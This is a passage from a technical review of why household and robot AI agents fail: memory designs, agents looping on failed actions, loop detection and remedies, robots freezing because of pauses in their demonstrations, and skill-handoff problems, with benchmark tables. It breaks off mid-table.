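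Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to put two pillows on a sofa. It puts the first one there, then sees it and treats it as the next pillow to move. It picks the pillow up, puts it down and repeats the cycle. Every action works, so no error message interrupts the loop. They tried 17 combinations of memory, reasoning and self-correction with GPT-5 mini on this task, and all failed.

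They also compared memory designs on seven ALFRED tasks, one of each type. The table shows the success rates for agents that alternated between reasoning and acting.

| Memory design | What it keeps | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | GPT-5 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple buffer | The most recent steps | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| ChatDB | Past interactions in a database | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | A short, changing list of useful lessons | 50 | 20 | 40 |
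| SimpleMem | Compressed summaries that the agent can search | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| MemoryBank | Past experience at several levels of detail | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| OpenClaw | Learned procedures and lessons | 30 | 20 | 10 |

No design is consistently best, and the simple buffer does about as well as any other, but the sample is too small to rank them. The results for GPT-5 mini are also inconsistent. The buffer ranks above MemoryBank in the table, but in a separate task-by-task list it succeeds on one of seven tasks and MemoryBank on two.

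In one task, the agent had to cool some bread and put it on the counter. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, it put the bread in the fridge, lost track of it and declared the task complete. With ChatDB, the same model had a record that the bread was cool and still in the fridge, so it worked out what remained, took the bread out and headed for the counter.

An agent can learn from a cheatsheet that bread cools in a fridge, but it also needs to know where the loaf is. In the task-by-task list, GPT-5 mini completed the heating or cooling task in four of 34 attempts, and three of those four used ChatDB. Four successes are weak evidence that ChatDB helps, but a database of events is a sensible way to track changes the agent can't see.

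### Steps with a counter and steps without one

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models each control a character in the same online survival game for seven hours. The models could give single commands or write programs that kept running between calls to the model. One project was a 37-piece shelter, which took hundreds of gathering and carrying actions. The game displayed how many pieces were in place.

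Five models finished all 37 pieces of the shelter. The same page of the housing guide described a door lock, which required only two units of wood and one of stone. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder installed the lock, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra went on to other things without installing it.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the models focused on the shelter, while the lock had no counter and was easy to forget. The potato task has the same structure if a person adds "and put the knife away" at the end. The game was run only once, with five finishers, and nobody tested it without the counter or with one for the lock. The two models may instead have read about the lock and decided it was not worth installing.

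Other parts of the game fit the explanation. Every model whose character began to starve eventually found food, because the game showed that something was wrong. But 12 of the 14 models filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and many entered the dungeon without full armour. Nothing forced them to prepare, so they had to remember to do it.

### Keeping the history or writing a record

Developers can give the agent its full history or have it work from a short record of the task state. A full history preserves details that nobody knew would matter, so the agent can reread them and correct an earlier misunderstanding. But it takes more computation to process as the job goes on, and the agent has to work out the current state again each time. In the pillow loop, the agent failed to do this even though the relevant event was recent. A long history also contains the agent's past mistakes,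 which Sinha and colleagues found can make further mistakes more likely.

A short record is easier to use, but any error in it can affect every later decision. Suppose a model updates the record after each of 78 skills and gets each update right 99% of the time. If nothing corrects its mistakes, the record has only a 46% chance of being entirely accurate at the end.

Different errors in an agent's record cause different mistakes. If the agent writes "slice heated" when it sends the command, and the microwave never starts, it will skip the heating. If it heats the slice but fails to write that down, it will heat it again. If it writes only that "a slice is hot", it may put a different slice on the counter. If the person changes the request to a cold slice, an old "heat the slice" entry will make the agent do unnecessary work. The agent has a chance of catching these errors only if it can see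 the history as well as the record.

The clearest benefits came from records kept by software with direct access to the facts. The simulator supplied the accurate task state in Bernat and colleagues' experiment and the correct sub-goals in Dai and colleagues', and the game counted the pieces of the shelter. When models wrote the record themselves, the results ranged from a large improvement in counting cube movements to a large drop in counting swings.

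It therefore makes sense for ordinary software to log whatever it can observe directly, such as which skills ran and whether a door is closed, and for the model to interpret the log. A log of this kind gave AtomTree's planner its largest gain on ALFRED. If the system also keeps some of the original images, the model can check the log against them. Dai and colleagues tested one such combination, MemER, which stores selected images and uses them to write sub-goals. It succeeded on 42.4% of all tasks, nearly as many as the best version in their own comparison. On tasks that required remembering which cubes had briefly lit up, MemER succeeded on 71%, compared with 23% for that version. It also needed almost five times as much computation as the VLA without memory.

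A robot's software has less information about the state of the world than a simulator does. It can log that the robot pressed the microwave's start button, but it can't detect whether the food got hot without a temperature sensor.

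## Why agents repeat actions that have already failed

An agent with an accurate memory can still get stuck in a loop, because the model sometimes repeats an action that its recent history records as a failure.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) includes an example from ALFWorld, the text version of ALFRED's household tasks. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations picked up a cloth, washed it in the sink and tried to put it in a cabinet. The game returned "Nothing happens." The agent repeated the command for more than 30 steps, getting the same response each time, until the attempt ended.

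### How a loop keeps going

Each round of the loop works like this:

1. The model gives every possible next action a probability, and "put the cloth in the cabinet" comes out on top.
2. The game replies "Nothing happens." The cabinet may be closed, the agent may be standing in the wrong place, or it may have named the wrong object. The reply is the same in every case.
3. The agent still holds the cloth and the cabinet looks as it did before. The only change is that the history now contains one more attempt and one more reply.
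4. The model calculates the probabilities again. Unless the new lines push the failed action below some alternative, it comes out on top again.

The agent's next action depends on decoding, the rule that turns the model's probabilities into an output. Deterministic decoding always takes the most likely option. Suppose the failed action has a probability of 60% and the failure doesn't change that. Deterministic decoding will pick it every time. If the software instead draws at random according to the probabilities, the chance of five more repeats in a row is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. Developers set the amount of randomness with a number called the temperature, where zero means none.

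Randomness can also come from the agent's surroundings. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model had to solve a mechanical puzzle. The model got stuck in fewer loops when its observations were noisier, and success was lower where loops were more common (a correlation of −0.69). Perhaps the noise helped because the model no longer received exactly the same input after each failure.

In some loops, like the one with the two pillows, every action works. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent looking for a pencil. The agent went to the right desk and received a list of objects that included the pencil, then examined the desk five times before picking the pencil up. Examining the desk worked, but it only returned the same list.

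### When a record of failure encourages a repeat

Language models learn to continue text, and repetition is one of the easiest patterns to continue. An agent's history can therefore make the model more likely to choose an action just by containing it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured this effect in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan gave each model a partly finished office task and a faulty command, then compared how likely the model was to write that command before and after the history showed it failing.

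After the failure, the faulty command's probability among four candidates rose from 6% to 54% on average. With deterministic decoding, the models never wrote the faulty command before the failure but reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases afterwards.

Gumaan also tested a version in which a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message. This splits the change into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{error}}}{p_{\text{before}}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{neutral}}}{p_{\text{before}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{error}}}{p_{\text{neutral}}}$$

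$p_{\text{before}}$ is the probability of the faulty command before the attempt, $p_{\text{neutral}}$ is its probability after an attempt with a neutral reply, and $p_{\text{error}}$ is its probability after an attempt with an error message. The first term on the right is the effect of having the command in the history at all, which accounted for 83% of the increase. The second term is the effect of marking the command as a failure.

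Better error messages therefore did little for these models. Neither cutting the message to a bare category nor adding a hint about the correct command made a measurable difference. Quoting the failed command in the message made a repeat somewhat more likely, as did each further failure of the same command.

The models in this experiment are tiny, and larger models from the same family copied less. By extrapolating a trend line, Gumaan estimated that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that estimate to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan advises against relying on it.

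### When the record is missing

Copying is only part of the problem, and deleting failed actions from the history would not fully solve it, because the record also helps the model avoid repeats. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. The paper counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier command and gets the same result. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that agents solve by calling software tools, the model looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the model had to summarise older steps to save space, and to 65.3% when the software cut them off instead.

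Chen and colleagues then removed the most recent completed command and its result from 300 shortened histories. The model repeated that command in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present.

This result seems to contradict Gumaan's, but Gumaan wrote the faulty commands, which the models would rarely have chosen without seeing them in the history. In the CodeGym histories, the model had chosen the commands itself. Removing one puts the model back where it was when it made that choice, and it tends to choose the same way again. Gumaan also found this when a model chose its own commands under deterministic decoding. Deleting each failure from the history raised the share of failed commands that repeated an earlier failure from 31% to 80%.

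Deleting failed actions from an agent's history can still help in some circumstances. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused Qwen3-8B partway through ALFWorld games and edited its history without changing the game. Inserting one to three failed actions lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, so the failures themselves accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points of the drop. Deleting the latest failure raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points. In a different set of games, deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points.

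These histories could contain other actions after the failure, so deleting the failure would leave the model with a different history from the one that led to the mistake. Gumaan's model, by contrast, went straight back to the same decision.

### Why repeating can be easier than moving on

An agent may also repeat a failed action because it hasn't learned what else to do. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can produce this behaviour even when the training examples mostly show progress.

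Suppose that in the examples, the expert repeats an earlier step with probability $p$ and otherwise does something useful. There are $n$ different useful actions, and the right one depends on the situation. If the model cannot tell the situations apart, its best strategy in training is to divide the remaining probability equally:

$$P(\text{repeat}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each useful action}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

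Suppose an expert repeats the last action 30% of the time ($p = 0.3$) and otherwise chooses evenly among five useful actions ($n = 5$). A model that learns to match the expert assigns a probability of 30% to repeating and 14% to each useful action. Under deterministic decoding, which picks the most probable action, the model always repeats, although the expert made progress 70% of the time.

If a household agent doesn't find the potato on the counter, the potato may be in any of a dozen cupboards and drawers. Opening any one of them gets only a small share of the probability, while looking at the counter again is a single familiar action.

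Pipis and colleagues tested how often language models loop, or write the same passage repeatedly, when solving competition mathematics problems. With deterministic decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its answers, while the 32-billion-parameter teacher model whose answers it was trained on looped in 4%. The small model looped on 51% of hard problems and 13% of easy ones. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the small model's answers were still longer than its teacher's. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it reduces repetition without teaching the model to solve problems more directly.

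### How often household agents loop

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, by a team from Imperial College London, Johns Hopkins University and City, University of London, contains the most detailed measurements of loops in household tasks. The team had three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model act directly from first-person images, choosing one named action at a time. The tests covered the 134 unseen tasks in the visual version of ALFWorld, with up to 55 steps per task.

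After a failed action, the model received a message that the action was invalid or out of reach and that the view had not changed. The message ended "Try a different next action." The model could also see a list of its previous actions, each marked as a success or failure.

The team recorded a persistent loop when the agent made the same request at least five times in a row or alternated between two actions for six steps. The three models used deterministic decoding.

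| ALFWorld result | 4B (%) | 9B (%) | 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed actions followed by the same request | 71.8 | 41.7 | 18.4 |
| Tasks with a persistent loop | 94.8 | 72.4 | 42.5 |
| Tasks completed | 1.5 | 6.0 | 26.9 |
| Attempts ended by repeated invalid actions | 64.9 | 40.3 | 14.9 |
| Attempts that ran out of steps | 32.1 | 35.1 | 44.8 |
| Attempts the agent stopped too early | 1.5 | 18.7 | 13.4 |

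Larger models were much better at trying something different after an action failed, but they still often didn't finish the task. Between the smallest and largest model, the share of attempts ended by invalid actions fell by 50 percentage points, while task success rose by about 25. The other 25 points were attempts that instead ran out of steps or stopped too early.

Many loops contained no failed action. The smallest model got into a persistent loop on 94.8% of tasks but had an action fail on only 73.9%, so at least a fifth of its tasks contained a loop in which every action worked. The team gives examples of agents that undo and redo the same change or turn back and forth between two views. The message "Try a different next action" can't help in these loops, because the software shows it only after an action fails.

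Deterministic decoding doesn't explain all of the loops either. Two models trained specifically for robots, MiMo-Embodied-7B and Embodied-R1.5-8B, still got into persistent loops on 87.3% and 92.5% of tasks when their decoding included some randomness. A third, RoboBrain2.0-32B, completed 9.7% of tasks with deterministic decoding and only 3.5% with random sampling.

Loops were also the main cause of failure for a stronger agent on the text version of ALFWorld. Bai, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDAG*, gave the agent a searchable library of written instructions for household skills. Using the model MiniMax-M2.7, it completed 94 of 140 tasks within a limit of 30 steps. They sorted the 46 failures:

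- *32 no-op loops.* The agent kept trying actions that got the reply "Nothing happens."
- *8 exhausted budgets.* The agent explored sensibly but ran out of steps.
- *6 early endings.* The agent stopped with the room in the wrong state. In five of these, it had put an object down without finishing a required change, such as heating or cleaning it.

In most of the loops, the agent was trying to handle an object that was somewhere else. It needed to go to the object first, but when its action failed, it searched the library for more advice on handling objects instead of moving. Bai and colleagues had already given it plenty of such advice.

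### Allowing only actions that can work

The remedy in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* prevents the model from choosing an impossible action. It divides each task into two phases.

In the first, the model looks for the objects it needs. Ordinary software lists the places the model has inspected and can remove them from its options. The software also checks the model's reports. For example, it records that a potato is in the fridge only after several views or a successful interaction support this.

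In the second phase, the model plans from these recorded facts without seeing any more images. Formal rules state what has to be true before each action and what the action changes. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true now, action $a$ is allowed when

$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$$

and the facts afterwards are

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

Here $\text{pre}(a)$ contains the conditions the action needs, $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts it makes false, and $\text{add}(a)$ contains the facts it makes true. To put a potato slice in the microwave, the agent must be holding the slice and the door must be open. Afterwards, the slice is in the microwave and the agent's hand is empty. As the model writes each action, the software blocks any text that cannot become an allowed action. This would have stopped the agent with the cloth from writing "put the cloth in the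 cabinet" while the cabinet was closed.

These rules still permit pointless actions, such as opening and closing the microwave repeatedly. The system therefore also searches over whole plans, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search that spends most of its effort on the most promising ones. A plan $\pi$ that doesn't reach the goal gets the score

$$V(\pi) = -h(s_\pi, G) - \lambda|\pi|$$

where $h$ estimates how far the final state $s_\pi$ is from the goal $G$, $|\pi|$ is the length of the plan and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. Opening and closing the microwave makes the plan longer without bringing the goal any closer, so it lowers the score.

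The team tested each part with the 27-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and 200 VirtualHome tasks. Every version planned from the facts the model had collected in the first phase.

| Planning method | ALFWorld (%) | VirtualHome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rules nor search | 15.4 | 61.0 |
| Rules only | 32.3 | 98.5 |
| Search only | 29.2 | 99.0 |
| Both | 95.5 | 99.0 |

On VirtualHome, either rules or search was enough. ALFWorld needed both, probably because its plans can run to 30 actions, while those in VirtualHome have at most eight. A model with only rules chooses allowed actions but may not move toward the goal, while one with only search wastes much of its effort on plans that could never run. With both, even the smallest model completed 90.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 26.9% for the largest model acting directly.

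The comparison favors the planning system, which starts with the benchmark's formal goals instead of an instruction in words. Someone also has to write the rules for every action. This is manageable in a simulator with a few dozen kinds of action, but a real kitchen has child locks, sticky drawers and microwaves that need two buttons pressed in the right order. A plan is guaranteed to be valid only if the rules are correct and the recorded facts are true. The second phase also receives no feedback while the plan runs, so if a robot dropped the slice on the way to the microwave, the remaining steps would no longer make sense.

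### Detecting a loop and breaking it

Most developers use a simpler check for repeated actions. Reflexion, a method from 2023, interrupted an ALFWorld agent when it kept getting the same response to the same action. The model then wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and restarted the task with that note in its input. OpenHands, a platform for software agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action gives the same result four times in a row. The test cases in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) begin after the third or sixth identical action, on the grounds that a person would normally have tried something else by the third.

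Detecting exact repeats is easy, but getting the agent to do something useful next is harder. Gumaan compared several responses by letting a model with half a billion parameters attempt 24 office tasks, with up to six steps for each:

| What the software does after a failure | Failed commands that repeat an earlier failure (%) | Attempts ending in a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
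| Keeps the command and error message | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed commands | 24 | 17 | 58 |
| Replaces the command with a short description of the failure | 16 | 8 | 33 |
| Prevents the model from writing the same command again | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Replaces the command and prevents repeats | 7 | 4 | 33 |
| Deletes the failed step | 80 | 67 | 33 |

Preventing repeats worked as intended but did not help the model solve more tasks. The plain instruction raised the success rate from 42% to 58%, a difference of four tasks, although its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation for the improvement.

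Chen and colleagues also found that forcing the model to try something different had little benefit on CodeGym. When their software refused duplicate commands and returned the earlier result instead, the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 46.7%, but the success rate stayed at about 25%. The model kept proposing commands it had already run in about 70% of tasks, as often as before. Asking it to reflect whenever it got stuck barely changed either figure.

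Training the model to break out of loops worked better. Chen and colleagues found loops in the model's own attempts, paired each repeated command with the first later command that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later one. Loops on CodeGym fell to 6.1% of tasks, and the model needed about a third as many steps. The success rate of the eight-billion-parameter model barely changed, but that of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model apparently had few better actions available when it stopped repeating itself. On ALFWorld, a version with more varied training cut loops from 55.2% to 27.6% of tasks but raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

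If the agent can't find another approach, the software can switch to a stronger model. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks in ordinary desktop software. A small, cheap model carries out most of each task, while an even smaller one checks its recent reasoning and actions for signs that it is stuck. When this detector raises an alarm, a stronger model takes over. A second detector picks out important stages of the task for the stronger model to check. Measured against labels from a larger language model, the first detector found 92% of the stuck passages, and 91% of its alarms were correct.

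With both detectors, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 43.3% to 58.2% when it could hand over to Kimi K2.5, a much larger model. Kimi K2.5 scored 60.1% on its own, but cost 13 cents per task instead of five. Neither detector uses images of the screen. A robot's detector would probably need camera images too, since a robot can describe its actions sensibly even when its gripper has missed the object.

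### When another try would have worked

Repeating a failed action is sometimes the right choice. Chen and Chen's ALFWorld script coped with random failures by repeating any ignored command, and a loop detector with a low threshold could have prevented these retries.

The sensible number of retries depends on how often an action fails by chance. Suppose 10% of the actions an agent attempts are impossible, and the others fail with probability $f$ on each try. After $k$ failures in a row, the probability that the action is impossible is

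$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9f^k}$$

| Failures in a row | Possible actions fail 30% of the time | Possible actions fail 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 18% |
| 2 | 55% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 47% |
| 4 | 93% | 64% |

In the ordinary ALFWorld game, an allowed action never fails by chance, so repeating a failed action in the same situation is useless. A robot, however, may need several attempts to pick up a wet potato. A single limit of four attempts for every action would let the ALFWorld agent waste three steps and might stop the robot too soon.

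Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, measured how much interruptions hurt performance in practice. They let four models end an attempt early if the task was finished or the model was stuck. In one version, they included this option in the model's instructions. In another, they asked the same model a separate yes-or-no question after every step about whether to exit. In the third, an attempt ended early only if both methods signaled an exit. The table shows success on ALFWorld's 134 text tasks.

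| Model | No early exit (%) | Exit instruction (%) | Separate check (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2 | 31.3 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

The separate check worked well for the smallest Llama model, cutting the average attempt from 33.4 steps to 9.6 while losing only three of 31 successes. Merely mentioning the option to exit eliminated 36 of Mistral 24B's 78 successes. Requiring both signals preserved success best overall but saved few steps for the larger models.

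A check that works well in one setting can hurt performance in another. The separate check that did so little harm to Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld reduced its success from 41.1% to 16.1% on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks on a grid, because the model gave up too early.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on what the alarm triggers. If it ends the attempt, the agent fails a task that a retry would have completed. If it calls in a stronger model, as in Wei and colleagues' system, the task can continue and the mistake only adds some computation. Lu and colleagues also had a stronger agent take over after an early exit, and report better results for the same total number of steps. A robot in a home could instead ask for help, and a person may need only a moment to notice that the cabinet is closed.

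## Why robots freeze or hesitate during a physical step

Sometimes the planner issues the right sub-goal and the robot still doesn't carry it out. For example, a robot instructed to put a potato slice in the microwave may bring the slice to the open door and stop a few centimetres short. Nothing is in the way and no error appears, but the software that moves the arm keeps outputting commands to hold still.

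### How a robot learns to stand still

People operating a robot to record demonstrations pause briefly before starting and again before a delicate movement, such as getting a slice through a microwave door. The recording continues during the pause, so the training data pairs many images of the robot in that position with the action "don't move".

A robot trained on recordings in which a person pauses to decide what to do may stop when it reaches the same position. Standing still leaves its view unchanged, so it responds to the next image by standing still again. The person moved on after making a decision, but the images don't show that decision.

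Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) ran into this problem in *Spa-Bench*, while testing whether VLAs understand phrases such as "third from the left". They recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a small robot arm. In 1,176 of them, the person paused for an average of about 41 frames (1.4 seconds) before starting. In early trials, some of the VLAs trained on these recordings stayed in the starting position.

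The models that froze were those that predict only a short way ahead. A VLA usually outputs a batch of movements at once, known as an action chunk. If a pause lasts $n$ frames and a batch covers $H$ frames, the share of the pause in which the whole batch says "don't move" is roughly

$$\max\left(0, \frac{n-H}{n}\right)$$

For a 41-frame pause, this gives:

| Model | Movements per batch | Share of the pause with a completely still batch |
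|---|---|---|
| VLA-0 | 8 | 80% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 16 | 61% |
| MolmoAct2 | 30 | 27% |
| π0.5 | 50 | 0% |

Tien-Smith and colleagues cut the opening pauses from the recordings used to train VLA-0 and one version of GR00T. They trained another version of GR00T on the full recordings, and it often stayed at the starting position until they began raising the arm before each attempt, by about 8 millimetres on average. They also trained different parts of the network in the two versions of GR00T, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

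Developers had known about the problem since at least 2024, when the OpenVLA team prepared demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The team deleted every "no-op", an action that barely moves the arm and leaves the gripper unchanged, because the model otherwise learned to imitate them and froze indefinitely. OpenVLA is especially vulnerable to pauses in demonstrations because it outputs one action at a time.

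Such filters are still common. *DIVA* (2026) describes one that removes negligible movements but always keeps changes to the gripper, which may open or close while the arm is still. *CogACT2* (2026) filters a collection of about 9,800 hours of demonstrations while protecting key events. Robots that collect their own demonstrations need filters too. In *Practice Makes Policies* (2026), a general model directs the robot, and the developers delete frames where the robot is idle while the model reasons.

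### How much of the failure is freezing

In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) measured how often robots froze during failed attempts. They trained a two-armed robot on nine simulated tasks, such as putting fruit in a bowl or a glass on a rack, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. The robot had 50 seconds per attempt, and 84.9% of its failed attempts contained a freeze. In a separate test, a physical three-fingered hand had to pick up a connector and plug it in, and 90% of its failed attempts contained a freeze.

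These figures don't show that freezing caused the failures. A robot that has knocked the fruit out of reach may stand still until time runs out because it has nothing useful left to do. That attempt would count as a failure with a freeze, even though the knock caused the failure.

During the freezes that Chen and colleagues studied, the network consistently proposed the same tiny movement rather than switching between two good options. Its proposed actions varied only about a sixth as much as they did at other times.

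Pauses in the data can't explain every freeze. The connector robot learned from a simulated expert that never paused. Chen and colleagues attribute its freezes to differences between the simulation and the real world, and to cameras that can't always distinguish two slightly different positions.

The wording of an instruction can also leave a robot motionless. In one task, Tien-Smith and colleagues told robots to leave a given number of objects in a bowl. They tested three VLAs on combinations of starting and final counts that were missing from the training instructions. All 150 attempts failed, almost always because the robot never moved. When they instead told the robots which object to move, the robots succeeded in 39 of 60 trials on the same kinds of scene. Each missing combination began with two objects in the bowl, and the robots may have learned to treat that scene as a finished job.

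Some pauses come from slow computation rather than from anything the robot learned. A robot normally carries out one batch of movements while the model computes the next, and it has to wait if the computation takes longer than the remaining movements. In the physical tests in *When to Switch* (2026), a robot that called its model 45 times per attempt spent 1.71 seconds waiting after the first call. With longer batches, it needed only 17 calls and didn't have to wait. However, longer batches also make the robot slower to react if something slips.

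### Copying the previous action

A network whose input shows what it has just done can also get stuck by learning to repeat it. Suppose a car records ten frames a second while it waits 20 seconds at a red light. Of those 200 stationary frames, 199 are followed by another stationary frame. A network that ignored the light and repeated its last action would therefore be right on 99.5% of those frames, but it would never drive off.

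In 2019, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert driving program in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks received the car's speed as an input, and because a stationary car in the recordings usually stayed stationary, they learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The simulated cars stopped too often and had difficulty starting again, which the researchers called the *inertia problem*. They then also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to use visual evidence about how fast the car should be going.

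Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine tested the underlying mistake in the same year, using simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, they printed the player's previous action on the screen. Networks trained with this extra information fitted the demonstrations well but played worse. During training, the expert's previous action helped them predict the next one, but when the networks played, the screen showed their own previous actions, including their mistakes.

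Chuan Wen and colleagues named this the *copycat problem* in 2020. They trained a second network to work out the previous action from the first network's internal summary of recent observations, and penalised the first network when the second succeeded. The summary then had to keep information about the scene while discarding the previous action, which was the easiest thing to copy.

Giving a robot memory can make it freeze. Recent images can help a VLA count how many times it has swung a cube, but they also show what the arm has been doing, which the model can learn to copy. In the training recordings, an arm that has been still for a second tends to stay still. Removing pauses from the recordings weakens that pattern, but copying recent motion can still make a moving arm overshoot.

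Household agents can copy useless actions as well as stillness. *Don't Copy the Teacher* (Min, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) studied tasks that people had carried out in a simulated home while discussing them by text message. People make needless movements that ALFRED's planning program does not. In 25% of the training demonstrations, the person put an object down and immediately picked it up again. E.T., the end-to-end network, did this in 47% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms. It often repeated the same useless action ten or more times.

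Part of the increase may come from failed attempts lasting longer, which gives the agent more chances to repeat itself. But putting an object down and picking it up again also returns the room to its previous state, so the network soon has to make almost the same choice again. FILM, which chooses sub-goals and leaves the actions to a fixed program, never put an object down and picked it up again.

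### When one skill ends where the next cannot begin

Skills that work well on their own may still fail when the robot combines them. Suppose the robot successfully picks up the potato slice, but by its edge, so that it hangs down from the gripper. Every demonstration of loading the microwave began with the slice held flat, in front of an open door. The loading skill therefore starts from a position its training never covered, and the arm may miss the opening or stop in front of it.

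This is the *handoff problem*, and testing skills separately can hide it. Suppose picking up and loading each succeed 90% of the time in their own tests. If 30% of successful pick-ups leave the slice at an awkward angle, and loading works only 20% of the time from there, the success rate for loading after a pick-up is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 69\%$$

The robot then completes both skills 62% of the time, instead of the 81% that the separate tests would suggest.

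Robots' Last Exam, released in November 2026, is a set of simulated jobs from real workplaces, including making milk tea, preparing coffee and scanning goods at a till. It tests subtasks both separately and as part of a complete job. *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 新浪科技, gives results for 16 complete jobs and 80 subtasks. When a subtask is tested separately, the simulator puts everything in the correct starting state. In a complete job, each subtask starts with whatever the model has left behind, such as loosely packed coffee or a cup slightly out of place.

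Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 of the 80 subtasks but two of the 16 jobs. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen 4 Max each completed more than a fifth of the subtasks but none of the jobs. Sina Technology (新浪科技) attributes the gap to the different starting states.

The need to get five subtasks right is enough to explain the gap between subtask and job success without bad handoffs, although they could still have caused many of the failures. If the 80 subtasks are spread evenly over the 16 jobs, each job has five. A model with an independent 48.75% chance of completing each subtask would finish $0.4875^5$, or 2.8%, of jobs. That is less than one job in 16, and Claude Opus 5.5 finished two. To measure the effect of handoffs directly, researchers would have to test the same subtask from both a prepared state and the states that a successful previous subtask leaves behind.

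Designers can reduce the problem by specifying when a skill can be used. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) recommends that a VLA used as a skill come with a description of the views it supports, the space it can work in and the conditions that end it. A planner could then turn the slice flat before calling the loading skill.

A poor ending condition makes handoffs worse. The system in *Practice Makes Policies* ends a movement once the robot's joints have barely changed for eight consecutive steps. This works when the robot stops because it has finished, but if it freezes in front of the microwave, the system would also end the movement and start the next skill with the slice still in the gripper.

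### Planning a household job and physically doing it

The physical part of the problem is large, as the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge shows. Teams had to control a simulated robot through 50 household jobs, and the human demonstrations averaged more than six minutes per job. The jobs come from BEHAVIOR-1K, which *Embodied First Exam* (2026) also includes in its collection of robot tests. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored about 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished jobs.

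The winners of the planning challenge that Bao and colleagues describe met the goal in 98% of BEHAVIOR tasks, but they only had to name the actions. Knowing which actions to take was clearly not enough to complete the tasks physically. The gap between the two challenges isn't a direct measure of physical difficulty, though, because they used different sets of tasks and different scores.

The 2025 winners also added a component to track which stage of the job the robot had reached, because different stages can look alike. Some apparent control failures therefore happen partly because the robot has no memory of which stage it has reached.

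### General-purpose models at the controls

General-purpose language models don't learn their movements mainly from robot demonstrations, so they should be less likely to imitate an operator's pauses. They have recently overtaken specialised systems on several tests. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks two language models above every system designed for robot control. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months.

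Physical tests show a similar jump. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, attempting each 30 times. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

But progress depends heavily on the kind of movement. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, in which models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. A model gets five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and can keep the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten attempts in new rooms.

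| Model | Score with partial credit (out of 100) | Successful attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

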